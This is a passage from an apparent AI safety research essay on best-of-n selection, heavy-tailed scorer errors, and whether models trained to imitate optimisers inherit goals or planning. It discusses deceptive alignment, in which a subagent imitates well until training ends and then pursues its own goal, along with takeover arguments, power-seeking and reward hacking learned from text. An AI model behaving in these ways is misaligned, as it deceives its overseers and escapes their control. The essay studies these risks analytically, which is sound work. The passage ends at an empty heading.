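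Khalaf and colleagues describe the rise and fall of the true score as inevitable, but their own theorem also allows it to keep rising, keep falling, or fall and then rise. The theorem says that the true score has at most one peak or trough for any bounded true reward, but more seem possible. Suppose an answer is good if its proxy score is between the 50th and 80th percentiles or in the top 1%, and bad otherwise. The chance of choosing a good answer is then 31% with one sample, 42% with three, 18% with 15 and 63% with 100. An engineer who finds a peak with only a few samples can't assume that the true score won't turn again.

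Khalaf and colleagues also give an algorithm for choosing n, which needs a sample of outputs with known true scores. The algorithm is practical for common errors, but less so for rare ones such as the van-hoarding plans. If those make up 0.1% of all plans, a sample of 500 has a 61% chance of containing none.

### Why heavy-tailed errors matter

How badly selection goes wrong depends on how often the scorer makes very large errors. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the score as U = V + X, where V is the plan's true value and X is the scorer's error. The error is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding a given error size shrinks more slowly than any exponential as that size grows. They then examine how V changes as we raise a threshold and keep only the plans with U above it.

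If a plan's true value V and the error X in its score are independent, and X is heavy-tailed enough compared with V, the average true value of the chosen plan returns to that of the base model as more plans are sampled, because almost every extreme score comes from an extreme error. If X instead has a sufficiently light tail and V has no upper limit, the average true value grows without limit.

For example, suppose the true value V is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the error has the same distribution, plans that score 10 have an average true value of 5, and plans that score 100 average 50. If the error is instead always at least 1 and exceeds any larger x with probability 1/x³, plans that score 10 have an average true value of only about 0.4, and plans that score 100 average about 0.04.

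Low KL divergence doesn't prevent this. With the same heavy-tailed error, one plan in a billion has an error above 1,000. A policy that produced such plans 1% of the time would raise its average score by about 15 points, at a divergence of only 0.15 nats. Best-of-2 has a divergence of 0.19 nats but would almost never select one of these plans. Limiting the number of samples therefore gives protection that a KL limit alone doesn't.

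Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models and found little sign of them. Scores for text written by a Llama chat model looked roughly normally distributed. They also searched directly for high-scoring token sequences. The best one they found was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would require 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by only 0.026.

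These models were small by today's standards, and a light-tailed score suggests, but doesn't prove, that the errors are light-tailed too. Kwa and colleagues expect real errors to depend on true value, and they warn that future scorers could have heavier tails. For example, a prediction of a plan's profit could be wrong by far more than a rating of its prose.

### Is a highly optimised plan dangerous whatever produced it?

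Veedrac's essay *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* argues that the danger comes from highly optimised plans, even if nothing in the system that produced them has a goal. In the essay's story, a user asks a text predictor how to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow. The predictor has no wants and no memory, and it can do only about ten seconds' worth of human thought at a time. It suggests buying them online. When the user asks for a better way, it writes a short script that prompts the predictor for ideas and for code to carry out each one, then runs the code.

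The user doesn't run the script, but Veedrac imagines that if someone did, the programs could improve and coordinate one another until they became a powerful optimiser. Veedrac argues that a model trained to give good answers will find effective ones, and that building an agent is a very effective way to do almost anything. The agent only carries out the plan, and it can be a crude script.

The van-hoarding example supports part of this. Best-of-1,000 reserves all the vans 63% of the time, and this can happen without the imitating proposer or the ranking scorer having a goal involving vans. But nobody in Veedrac's story selects among answers. The predictor is at zero nats from its base distribution, so the script must already be a fairly likely answer to the question. The essay doesn't estimate how likely, and it says that building an agent works so well by a coincidence that nobody optimised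 for. MIRI's summary makes the related point in favour of quantilisers that if people would rarely hand a task over to a maximiser, a quantiliser based on their behaviour will rarely do it either.

In the essay's comment thread, one reader objects that most highly optimised outputs are harmless. For example, an extremely precise measurement of a piece of wood is only a number on paper, even if the equipment needed to take it could be dangerous. Veedrac replies that the measurement is safe because the task leaves little room for different answers. This limits the argument to open-ended tasks. A planner with a budget and internet access has many more ways to score highly than a robot with three routes to choose from, which can't do much harm by choosing well.

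Another reader calls "general optimality" a fake concept, since no method can compress every possible book. Veedrac answers that this matters only in a world where no observation helps predict another. That seems right, because a planner only needs to be good at the kinds of problems it encounters.

A stronger objection is that agency and optimisation power are not independent. The commenter points out that an agent has to think while carrying out a plan as well as when making it. For example, the delivery robot's best fixed plan is to take the canal path, for an average return of 10. Suppose instead that it can see from the first junction whether the lift bridge is up. When the bridge is up, it can turn off and deliver in 13 minutes, for a return of 7. This raises its average return to 0.75 × 12 + 0.25 × 7 = 10.75, which no fixed plan can match.

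Veedrac replies that producing good next steps is still different from wanting to carry them out. This is true of the parts, since a proposer and a scorer can supply good steps without either having a goal. But a program that repeatedly observes, samples and selects adapts to what happens, so its behaviour is goal-directed. In an uncertain world, a system can get some of the return only by adapting in this way. Veedrac's claim is therefore more convincing for a plan that works without adjustment, such as a machine design, than for a long task with surprises.

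The user in the story is safe because running the script is a separate decision. One commenter predicted that someone would build a tool to run a model's code at the press of a button. Coding agents now routinely run the code they write, so the decision to run the code often comes before anyone has seen the plan.

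## Should imitating an optimiser be expected to produce one?

Training a model to imitate people who plan probably gives it some ability to plan, because their decisions are hard to predict without planning. There is less reason to expect it to pursue goals of its own, or to seek far more resources than the people it copied. Plain imitation has no requested return, filter or scorer, so any optimisation must come from the demonstrators or from whatever the network learns to do to predict them.

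Three claims are easy to confuse here. The first is that the imitator inherits the demonstrator's goals. If the couriers want their speed bonus, a robot that copies them may also look for a fast route when a road closes. The second is that the imitator acquires its own search process, so that somewhere in its network it compares routes before choosing one. The third is that the imitator outperforms the demonstrator.

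A robot trained to imitate couriers could inherit their goal, search for routes, or outperform them, and any of these can happen without the others. It could inherit the goal by memorising what couriers do at every kind of barrier, with no search. It could work out routes only to predict which one a courier would take, without sharing the courier's goal. It could also outperform every courier without doing either. If each courier takes a wrong turn at one junction in ten, independently of the rest, a robot that always takes the most common turn will make almost no mistakes.

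### Krueger's argument

In his post *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019), David Krueger argues that a flexible model that favours simple explanations, trained on human decisions, should come to approximate the process behind those decisions, which involves planning. He adds that because the approximation won't be exact, the model may contain a planning process with the wrong aims, and that such a process would probably have instrumental goals and be dangerous.

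In Krueger's example, a person plans over a limited period, or has a limit on how much any outcome can matter to them. A model trained to imitate this person might infer a planner without these limits. The same could happen with any demonstrator whose decisions look like long-range planning. Krueger thinks imitation is especially likely to produce a mesa-optimiser, which is a learned model that does its own optimising.

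The first step is plausible because a short route-finding procedure covers every possible road layout, while a list of what couriers do in each one would be enormous. But a network might instead learn rules of thumb that predict couriers well enough, especially if the couriers use rules of thumb themselves.

The danger depends on which mistakes the model makes. Krueger later said he was worried about superhuman planning, which is presumably simpler than human planning because human limits take extra description. Suppose a program for an unlimited planner is 20 bits shorter than one with the couriers' limits. A learner that weights each program by 2^(−length) initially gives the unlimited planner 2²⁰ (about a million) times as much weight.

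But suppose each decision that reveals the couriers' limits doubles the odds in favour of the human-like planner. The two planners are equally likely after 20 such decisions, and after 40 the odds favour the human-like planner by a million to one, because the evidence accumulates while the unlimited planner's advantage from simplicity stays fixed. The unlimited planner remains more likely only if the records contain few such decisions. If they contain only route choices on trips of under an hour, a planner that looks an hour ahead and one that looks a year ahead may choose the same routes every time, but they might behave very differently on a job that lasts a month.

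Krueger also gives reasons for doubt. Mistakes in imitating a person may be fairly harmless, and engineers could restrict the model to rule out planning-like solutions. He says he is very uncertain how much the problem matters.

### Would a good imitator take control?

*Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) argues that an advanced imitator of humans is very unlikely to take total control of humanity and then cause or allow its extinction. No human has ever had such control, and very few who gained it would accept extinction. A model that did both would be easy to tell from a person, which should not be true of an advanced imitator.

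Under a forum post about Cohen and Hutter's article, one reader objects that nobody has taken total control because nobody has been able to, so we can't learn from history what people would do with that ability. Another reader replies that extra wealth matters less to people the more they have, so a good imitator would also stop seeking power at some point. The first reader would be surprised if fewer than 10% of people would take ten trillion dollars without broad consent, given the chance.

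I think the objection succeeds against the claim about control but leaves the claim about extinction mostly intact. Even the reader who raised it is fairly confident that the vast majority of people wouldn't want human extinction.

The argument also has little bearing on ordinary instrumental behaviour. If the couriers hide spare batteries from one another, a robot that imitates them well will hide batteries too. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues argue in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* that training on human text plausibly leads a model to imitate human drives such as self-preservation. Michael Cohen is an author of both papers, and their positions are compatible because most people protect themselves without trying to rule the world.

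### Is the stronger planner really simpler?

Cohen and Hutter then answer six arguments that imitators are dangerous, including a version of Krueger's. In their version, the imitator finds that some human actions are most simply described as the best way to achieve X. In similar situations, it does whatever is truly best for X, which typically means taking control of people and resources.

They reply that a predictor has to fit all its data. No human has ever taken over the world to be sure of finishing a task, and even someone who agonises for hours over the wording of a paper is easy to distinguish from a planner that would. A theory in which people usually act like people but occasionally act optimally would be needlessly complicated. If a small change to a theory improved its fit, training would probably make that change.

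This argument is convincing against a planner that would seize control in everyday situations, because every ordinary decision in the data is evidence against such a planner. It is less convincing against Krueger's original example, since a planner with too long a horizon needn't do anything unusual on a short trip. Krueger has also suggested that a network might learn planning in general before it learns the limits of human planning, and be dangerous until it learns those limits.

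A complicated theory can also survive if the data never test it, as Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) show in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*. Any theory of how the demonstrator behaves can be extended with a rule to start maximising reward once some event has happened. The original and extended theories predict the same actions until the event, so no amount of data from before it can separate them. A Bayesian imitator, which weighs every theory by its prior probability and its fit to the data, penalises the extended theory only for its extra length.

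If the rule adds 30 bits, the imitator gives this switch a probability of roughly 2⁻³⁰, or one in a billion, so an imitator acting alone would almost never make the switch for this reason. But reward training could make it nearly certain at a KL divergence from the imitator of about 21 nats (30 × ln 2), even if the demonstrators would never behave that way. More data hardly helps, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring. The result is mainly a warning about using an imitator as the base for reward training, which is how developers build most leading language models.

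### Planning without carrying out the plan

Another argument, from a 2023 post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, is that an imitator that can simulate a person working out how to reach a goal must contain the ability to do that reasoning. In Cohen and Hutter's version, this ability is a planning subroutine, which then finds that controlling humans is the best way to reach its goal.

They reply that human planning is fairly good but a bit lazy, and that predicting people doesn't require planning that uses every available resource. They add that a planning subroutine needs a goal, a set of available actions and a model of what those actions do, and that it returns a plan without carrying it out. To predict a manager, for example, an imitator might work out which emails would get computers manufactured, but no computers get made unless someone sends those emails.

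This reply is strong for a system that only makes predictions, but engineers who use an imitator as an agent connect its predicted keystrokes to a real keyboard, so the emails are actually sent. The system then carries out the plan it predicts the manager has made. The risk depends on the manager's goals and on how accurately the imitator has learned the limits of the manager's planning. The reply also treats planning as a separate module with clear inputs, which may not be true of a neural network whose weights serve several functions at once.

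Bengio and colleagues aim for a system that predicts agents without being one. They propose training a predictor without feedback from the effects its outputs have after deployment, and putting any agency in separate code that people can inspect.

### An imitator that hides its goal

Cohen and Hutter adapt the deceptive-alignment argument from a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and others. The argument compares two networks that predict people equally well. One simulates a person and outputs the result. The other contains a subagent with a goal of its own. The subagent understands that training will change the network if its imitations are poor, so it imitates well until training ends and then acts on its goal. Hubinger and his co-authors claim only that this might happen, and Cohen and Hutter note that the 2019 paper's examples involve reinforcement learning.

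Cohen and Hutter's first objection is that the subagent would need to believe that it runs on a computer on Earth, that its outputs affect its future weights, and that its later outputs will affect the world. Training selects only for accurate predictions, so the subagent could do equally well if it assumed that its world ended after each prediction.

This seems less reassuring for language models. A model that predicts text about machine learning has to learn something about weight updates and deployment, so much of the necessary information is in its data. Cohen and Hutter would say that knowing about computers is different from modelling one's own effect on them. The deceptive-alignment argument is still missing the step from the first to the second, but text about AI systems could make that step easier.

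Their second objection is that training would erode the subagent. During training, its only useful job is to approve the output of the part that imitates people, and, as they put it, "a rock could do that". The network would perform better if it used the subagent's weights for something else. They expect the unused ability to fade if the two parts share weights, much as a network trained to recognise both pictures and music would get worse at recognising music if training continued only on pictures.

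I find this objection stronger, though the pressure on the subagent could be slight. If it already approves the imitation with probability 0.9999, replacing it with a part that always approves would reduce the average loss by at most 0.0001 nats per prediction. The rest of the pressure depends on how useful the subagent's weights would be for the network's other work. Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that this argument isn't conclusive and that it depends on the network's architecture.

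### Three less direct routes

Yudkowsky's attention-director argument, from 2008, says that good prediction may require choosing what to think about, and that a part of the network that makes those choices to improve accuracy might try to gain control of the world's resources. Cohen and Hutter answer that accuracy on the next prediction is a very short-term goal, and that this part has no experience of affecting anything outside the computation, so the simplest model of its actions includes only effects inside it. Their answer works best for a single prediction. If the system uses tools or writes notes that it reads later, its choices visibly affect what it sees next.

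Paul Christiano's Cartesian-demon argument (2016) concerns predictors that consider a vast range of possible explanations for their data. One such explanation is that intelligent beings in another world are broadcasting the data and plan to insert harmful errors later. Cohen and Hutter reply that any such explanation includes a rule for choosing which world to imitate, and that using the rule directly is simpler than adding beings who use it. Their reply is persuasive if the rule is simpler to state without the beings, but Christiano disputes that it is.

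The character-destiny argument comes from a 2022 story by Gwern Branwen. In it, a language model decides that it is a superintelligent AI in a story, and continues the story by taking over the world. Cohen and Hutter answer that a human author doesn't know how to do that, so an imitation of the author wouldn't contain a working plan. This answer relies on the imitator's plans being no better than the author's.

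### Predicting more than a person could do

Yudkowsky (2023) argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that predicting text accurately can require more ability than its writer has. Suppose a web page lists products of two primes, each followed by its factors. The writer chose the primes and multiplied them, which is easy. A model reading from left to right sees the product first, so it has to factor it to predict the factors.

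With four-digit primes, a model that can't factor and treats all 1,061 as equally likely has a loss of about 7 nats on the first factor, while a model that can factor has only two candidates and a loss of 0.7 nats. Training therefore favours a factoring procedure that the writer never used. Imitation here could produce a new search process without the model inheriting any goal.

Yudkowsky gives more everyday examples. A scientific paper reports results that its authors couldn't have predicted, and a rapper may spend an hour on lines that the model has to predict immediately. Commenters point out that these examples describe the training task, while the title makes a claim about the trained model. Training can keep rewarding improvement beyond human level even if the network never reaches that level.

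A model with superhuman predictive ability wouldn't necessarily act in superhuman ways. Yudkowsky compares it to an actress who can predict a person's mistakes and makes the same mistakes when playing that person. Such a model would reproduce the flaws in the author's plan for taking over the world, which supports Cohen and Hutter's answer to Branwen. Its extra ability would show when the most likely continuation required it, such as the factors of a new number. It could also show if engineers selected or rewarded outputs for being better than a person's.

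### A guarantee for imitators that ask for help

These arguments are informal, but *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) proves a theorem about one unusual kind of imitator, an agent that can ask the demonstrator to act for it at any step. The environment never resets, so the agent can't recover from a disaster by starting again.

The imitator keeps a shortlist of the most probable theories of the demonstrator. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any theory on the shortlist gives it, and otherwise asks the demonstrator for help. Suppose one theory gives left a probability of 0.7 and right 0.3, while another gives each 0.5. The imitator goes left with probability 0.5, goes right with probability 0.3, and asks for help with probability 0.2. As it learns, the theories differ less and it asks less often.

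Let w be the prior probability of the true theory, and let α be the threshold for the shortlist, where a smaller α keeps more theories. The true theory stays on the shortlist throughout with probability at least 1 − α/w. For a bad event that has probability p over t steps when the demonstrator acts, the theorem gives

P(bad event under the imitator, with the true theory always on the shortlist) ≤ t²s / [ln X − 3 ln ln(1 + X^(1/3))]³,

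where s = (number of actions) × (24/w + 12)/α³ and X = t²s/(27p). The right-hand side tends to zero as p does, so events that are sufficiently unlikely under the demonstrator stay unlikely under the imitator.

The numerical guarantee is very weak, though. With two actions, 100 steps, w = 0.1 and α = 0.001, the limit is below 1 only if p is less than about one in 10^74,000. The true theory also has up to a 1% chance of dropping off the shortlist, in which case the limit doesn't apply.

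The imitator did much better than this in a small simulation, where it learned to recommend restaurants for a travel agent whose clients quit if the recommendations didn't suit them. It asked for help about 487 times on average over 32,768 steps, or on roughly 4% of recommendations, and no client quit in any of the 20 runs.

The theorem assumes that the true theory is among those the imitator considers, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda call infeasible in many settings. Engineers also have to choose α well without knowing w. The environment and the demonstrator must respond to an action the same way regardless of who chose it, which may not hold if people treat an AI system differently from a person.

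An ordinary neural network doesn't meet these conditions. Gradient training usually produces one set of weights rather than a shortlist of theories, and engineers usually deploy the network without a demonstrator to ask. Some researchers have trained several imitators and asked for help when they disagreed, which is closer to the theorem's design. The exact version of that design requires too much computation for realistic problems, and Cohen and colleagues could not test it as a base for reward training.

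Ordinary prediction training also reduces the wrong KL divergence, KL(demonstrator ‖ imitator), which can stay small even if the imitator sometimes does things the demonstrator never would. If the imitator takes a harmful action that the demonstrator never takes 1% of the time, and otherwise copies perfectly, this divergence is only about 0.01 nats, while KL(imitator ‖ demonstrator) is infinite.

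### Every policy fits some reward

Any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability maximises some reward function plus a bonus for randomness. Finding such a reward function for an imitator would therefore not by itself show that the imitator had inherited a goal.

A policy m is soft-optimal for a reward r if it maximises the average total of r(s,a) − λ ln m(a|s), where the second term is the bonus and λ sets its size. Given any policy π, let the reward be r(s,a) = λ ln π(a|s). The average contribution of each step is then

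average of [λ ln π(a|s) − λ ln m(a|s)] = −λ D(m‖π).

KL divergence is never negative, so no step can contribute more than 0 on average. The policy π gets 0 at every step, so it is soft-optimal. With λ = 1, the couriers' choices at the depot are soft-optimal for rewards of ln 0.2 = −1.61 for the canal path, −0.69 for the high street and −1.20 for the ring road. Finding a reward that fits is not evidence of a goal, because the same method gives a reward for a robot that drives at random or spends most of its time pushing against a barrier.

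This reward is one of many. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that π is soft-optimal for

r(s,a) = λ ln π(a|s) + v(s) − γ × (average of v over the next state),

where γ is the discount factor and v can be any function of the state. Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, give the same family as the complete set of compatible rewards. Setting v to zero gives the log-policy reward. Other choices of v can move the reward from the turn at the depot to what happens further along the route.

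These rewards fit the same records but imply different behaviour when the roads change. The proof for the log-policy reward doesn't depend on where any action leads, so π remains soft-optimal however the environment changes. A robot that maximised this reward would keep turning onto the canal path 20% of the time after the path closed, while a robot that maximised a reward for arriving would reroute. Cao and colleagues prove that observing behaviour in two sufficiently different environments with the same reward can identify that reward up to a constant. The route-blocking test therefore gives better evidence of an inherited goal than finding a reward that fits the records.

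## What have models trained to imitate optimisers been found to learn?

Some models trained only to predict an optimiser have learned to do part of the optimising themselves. Transformers trained on records of reinforcement learning can improve their own return on new tasks, and a chess network trained to match the results of a search looks ahead to its own next move. Most of these models perform worse than the optimisers they copied. The evidence that they inherited a goal comes from narrow families of tasks.

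### Copying a learner

Algorithm distillation trains a model to imitate a reinforcement-learning algorithm as it learns, whereas imitation learning usually copies an expert. In *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022) ran such an algorithm on many separate tasks and saved its actions and rewards, from the early failures to the late successes. They trained a transformer to predict each action from the episodes before it. They then froze the weights and let the model act in new tasks, with the record of its own attempts as input. Unlike Decision Transformer, the model received no target return.

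Predicting a learner's actions can require learning. Suppose a model is trained on records of a robot delivering parcels in many towns, where the canal path is faster in half of them and the high street in the other half. In each town, the robot tries the canal path on its first trip and the high street on its second, then repeats whichever returned more. A model that ignores the returns can only guess the route of the third trip, for an average loss of ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while one that compares them predicts it perfectly. Choosing routes itself in a new town, the model that compares returns would settle on the faster one by its third trip without any change to its weights.

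From the fourth trip on, a model can predict the learner by copying the previous trip, so it learns to compare returns only from the third trip. It would not learn this from records that began after the learner had settled on a route. Laskin and colleagues found a similar contrast: the same kind of model, trained only on expert episodes, failed to learn in most new tasks. When they filled its input with a mediocre agent's episodes, it improved slightly and then stayed near that agent's level, while the model trained on learning histories kept improving until it was nearly optimal. The history-trained model needed two to four episodes of context to learn this well, because a shorter record shows too little of the improvement.

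Most of the test tasks hid the goal. In Dark Room, the agent has 20 steps to find an invisible square on a 9 × 9 grid, and only the reward shows that it has arrived. Dark Key-to-Door hides a key and a door, which gives 6,561 possible tasks, and training covered fewer than 2,000 of them. Watermaze is a three-dimensional maze that the agent sees as pixels. The researchers compared algorithm distillation with RL², which uses reward to train a network to adapt over several episodes, and they trained RL² for a billion steps. Algorithm distillation matched RL²'s final return in the dark rooms and came within 13% of it in Watermaze.

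The hidden square moves from task to task, so the outcome the model keeps bringing about is reward. This fits the definition of return-seeking, at least within these families of tasks. The model also chose repeatedly among ten options in a different task, where the odd-numbered options had given higher rewards in 95% of the training data. When the even-numbered options usually gave higher rewards in the test, the model still did nearly as well as the algorithm it had copied, so a habit from training is an unlikely explanation. But in the dark rooms, reaching the square and receiving the reward are the same event, so the results can't show which the model would pursue if the two were separated.

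The model also learned new tasks from much less experience than the source algorithm needed, although the source reached a slightly higher return in the end. Much of this speed comes from how the researchers made the records that the model learned to imitate, which make the source look faster than it was. In the dark rooms, the source algorithm ran 100 copies of the agent in parallel, and the researchers saved each copy's record separately. If each copy played 1,000 episodes, the algorithm used 100,000 in total, but each record shows the whole improvement in 1,000. In a test with a single copy, the researchers kept only every tenth episode, which also makes the source look faster.

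*Scaling Algorithm Distillation for Continuous Control with Mamba* (2025) reports that this trick makes learning unstable if the histories become too sparse. Another shortcut is to skip the real learner and generate records by adding random noise to an optimal policy. In a version of Dark Room with safety costs, *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that a model trained this way failed to generalise to unfamiliar environments, and attributes this to artificial records that don't show how learning really proceeds. Long episodes were the original method's main obstacle, since several have to fit in the context. *Scalable In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Algorithm Distillation* (2026) presents a method that compresses older experience into a memory, and generally matches or exceeds the original's performance with much shorter contexts.

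### Predicting the best action

Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, trained what they call a decision-pretrained transformer. The model receives some recorded interactions with an unknown task and predicts the best action in a given state. It is trained on the correct actions, which come from a policy that has already solved the task, rather than on the process of finding them.

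The model can't be sure which task it faces, so its loss is lowest when its probabilities reflect the evidence. If D is the record so far and τ is a possible task,

P(a | s, D) = Σ_τ P(τ | D) × P(a is the best action in s | τ).

Suppose the robot's trips so far leave an 80% chance that the canal path is the fastest route in town and a 20% chance that the high street is. The model then takes the high street one time in five, which provides more data about that route. Although training doesn't reward exploration, the model explores because it chooses each route as often as that route is likely to be the fastest. This is equivalent to sampling a possible task in proportion to its probability and acting as if it were the real one. Lee and colleagues prove this equivalence for a model that fits its training data perfectly. In tasks with several steps, the equivalence also requires the model's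 input to include the actions it has already taken in the episode. In their simulations with five options and noisy rewards, the trained model matched algorithms designed for exploration.

The formula also rules out some instrumental behaviour. Suppose the robot can spend a minute at a kiosk that displays the fastest route. A courier who knows the town never stops there, so stopping is not the best action in any possible task. The model therefore gives it zero probability, even when the information would save the robot far more than a minute. A model trained by algorithm distillation could learn to use the kiosk if the learners it copied used it.

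Lee and colleagues tested their decision-pretrained model on unfamiliar tasks in a 10 × 10 version of Dark Room, training it on 80 goals and holding out 20. Given records of random behaviour with an average return of 1.1, the model averaged 61.5 in episodes of 100 steps. Algorithm distillation did worse from random records because it learns to improve somewhat on the behaviour in its context rather than go straight to the best behaviour. In another test, the decision-pretrained model combined parts of two demonstrated routes to reach a third goal, which return-conditioned models had struggled to do.

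The theoretical upper limit on lost reward grows in proportion to how much more common a task is in testing than in training, so it guarantees nothing for tasks that were absent from training, as the 20 goals were. The network generalised beyond this guarantee, but only to new goals, noise levels and dynamics in simple simulations. More recent work, such as *Vintix II* (2026), aims to scale up the method.

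Whether this model surpassed its demonstrator depends on whether the demonstrator is the algorithm that collected the records or the source of the training answers. In one experiment, the options' rewards shared a hidden structure that the algorithm ignored. The model learned to use this structure and clearly outperformed the algorithm. But its training answers always named the best option, which the algorithm didn't know. Good demonstrations can be enough to train the model without perfect answers, since the Dark Room results barely changed when the researchers used the actions of agents trained by PPO instead.

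### Chess without search

Chess engines optimise by searching through future positions. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested how much of this ability a network can learn from an engine's evaluations. They used the engine Stockfish to evaluate every legal move in about 530 million positions, then trained transformers to predict the evaluations. The largest, with 270 million parameters, reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast online games against humans. Memorisation can't explain this result, because almost every game soon reaches positions that were not in the training data.

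This model is itself a value function. It estimates the chance of winning after each legal move, and the program plays the move with the highest estimate, as in Q-learning. The study's pure imitators were smaller networks that learned only which move Stockfish preferred. One of these solved 65.7% of test puzzles, while a network of the same size that learned evaluations solved 83.3%. Much of that difference seems to come from the amount of data, since each position provides one preferred move but about 29 evaluated ones.

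The researchers also held a tournament that included Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine whose network learned by imitating search.

| Player | Searches during play | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, as used for the training data | Yes | 2711 | 99.8% |
| Largest transformer trained on Stockfish | No | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Leela, with 400 search simulations per move | Yes | 2858 | 99.6% |
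| Leela, policy only | No | 2292 | 88.6% |

By the usual rating formula, a 412-point gap means the transformer would score only about 9% of the points in a match against the Stockfish version it learned from. Ruoss and colleagues leave open whether larger networks would close the gap.

The transformer also sometimes failed to finish games it was winning. In an overwhelming position, many moves get the top evaluation, and the network has no memory of what it played before. It could therefore evaluate each position well but still switch between different ways of winning until the game was drawn. To avoid this, the researchers let Stockfish choose the move when the five best moves all had an estimated winning chance above 99%.

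### Look-ahead inside Leela

Leela's training games come from a search that explores promising lines of play, guided by one of Leela's own networks. The policy learns to match how often the search visited each move. If 930 of 1,000 visits go to a knight sacrifice, the policy's target for that move is 93%. Better policies then guide better searches, so this is a form of expert iteration that uses search instead of a filter. The network also has a value output, which learns to predict who wins and shares most of its layers with the policy. Some of what those layers compute may therefore come from learning to predict the winner rather than from imitation.

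Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied a chess network trained on searches by an earlier model. They switched off the external search and tested whether the network, when choosing a move, already represents the move it should make after the opponent's reply. They used about 22,500 puzzles that the network solves but a weaker version does not.

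One test used a probe, a simple model that predicts a particular fact from the network's internal activity. The probe identified the later move 92% of the time, compared with 15% when applied to a network with random weights. This shows that the information is present in the network's activity, but not that the network uses it.

To test whether the network uses information about the later move, the researchers also replaced the activity at one square of the board with activity from a slightly altered position. When they did this in one layer at the square where the later move would land, the log odds of the correct current move fell by 1.88 on average, which would lower a probability of 50% to 13%. For the most influential of the unrelated squares, the log odds fell by only 0.55. In over a tenth of the puzzles, cutting a single connection between the two moves' landing squares lowered the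 log odds by more than 1.5.

This is strong evidence that the later move affects the choice of the current one. Of these results, it comes closest to showing that an imitator acquired its own search process. However, Jenner and colleagues tested only one line of play, so they did not show whether the network compares several. They also chose puzzles likely to need look-ahead. A follow-up, *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025), identified more of the components involved.

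Look-ahead doesn't always determine the move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read off the move each layer of the same network would choose. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which a middle layer chose the right move but the final output did not. The same probes and interventions showed that look-ahead was still working in these puzzles. In 97% of them, the network's value output was higher for the correct move than for the one the policy chose.

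The later layers favoured cautious play, but 87% of the puzzles required a sacrifice. When Sandmann and colleagues altered the network's activity to put less weight on the opponent's threats, it solved 72% of the puzzles it had got wrong. The search used in training gave the correct moves 93% of its visits on average, so the imitation target did not cause the errors. Positions like these had probably never come up in training, and a caution that usually works outweighed the correct calculation. Most of these tests used one network, but they show that a model can contain both look-ahead and a value estimate without acting on either.

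### Value signals in a language model

A model with no critic may also compute something like a critic's learning signal. In Q-learning, that signal is the temporal-difference error, the gap between what the agent expected and what it now expects after one more step:

δ = r + γ max_a′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a).

Here r is the reward for the step, s′ is the new state, Q is the estimated return and γ is the discount factor. Suppose the robot expects a return of 10 from the canal path and takes 4 minutes to reach the lift bridge, for a reward of −4. If the bridge is up, the rest of the trip will return 8, so with no discounting the error is −4 + 8 − 10 = −6. If the bridge is down, the rest will return 16 and the error is +2. The bridge is down on three days in four, so the errors average zero and the estimate of 10 can stay.

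In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (2024), Demircan, Saanum and colleagues looked for this signal in Llama 3 70B, which they describe as trained only to predict text. The model played a game with two choices in a row and a reward only after the second. Q-learning predicted the model's choices better than a rule based only on immediate reward, but by at most about 0.03 nats per choice.

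The researchers then used sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's activity down into simpler features. The feature that best matched the temporal-difference error had a correlation of 0.58 with it, so it accounted for about a third of the error's variation. When they switched this feature off, the model earned less reward and behaved less like a Q-learner. Switching off an unrelated feature didn't make the model behave less like a Q-learner.

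In another experiment, the model read records of Q-learning agents crossing a small grid and had to predict their next actions. It did better when the records contained the true rewards than when they contained random ones. Switching off four features that tracked the agents' temporal-difference errors made its predictions much worse, while switching off unrelated features had little effect. The model seems to predict a Q-learner partly by computing some of the same quantities that the Q-learner computes.

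Demircan and colleagues found a similar signal when the model read a random walk through a network of places, with no rewards. The signal tracked errors in predicting which places would come later, and switching it off lowered the model's accuracy on the next place from 24.3% to 18.9%. The same computation can therefore serve prediction alone, so finding it doesn't show that the model has taken on the Q-learner's goal. The researchers could also read from the model's activity which places linked separate parts of the network, although the model didn't need this information to predict the next place. They didn't test by intervention whether the information affected anything.

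The study covers one language model, and the researchers trained the autoencoders on the same kinds of tasks they then analysed. They suggest repeating the work on other models and with more general autoencoders.

### Resources and power

None of these experiments tests for power-seeking. The key in Dark Key-to-Door earns its own reward, so the model would be rewarded for collecting it even without the door, although collecting it looks instrumental. Chess networks protect pieces that help them win, but their training rewarded only winning, so nobody can vary the goal and see whether the networks still gather material.

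Algorithm distillation would allow a better test. An experimenter could train the model on learners in ordinary dark rooms, then add a lamp that reveals the goal's location. If the model learned to fetch the lamp first across many rooms, it would be gathering a resource that none of its demonstrators had used.

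## Can a language model pick up reward-seeking from text alone?

A language model can learn to hack rewards from text alone, and the hacking spreads to tasks the text didn't cover. There is less evidence that such a model pursues reward rather than acting the way it expects a certain kind of AI to act. Most of the models tested had already had reward-based training, so the text may have brought out an existing tendency.

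Text can reach a model through its training data or its prompt. In the training experiments below, the stage under study trains the model only to predict text. Prompting does not change the model's weights.

### Examples of minor hacks

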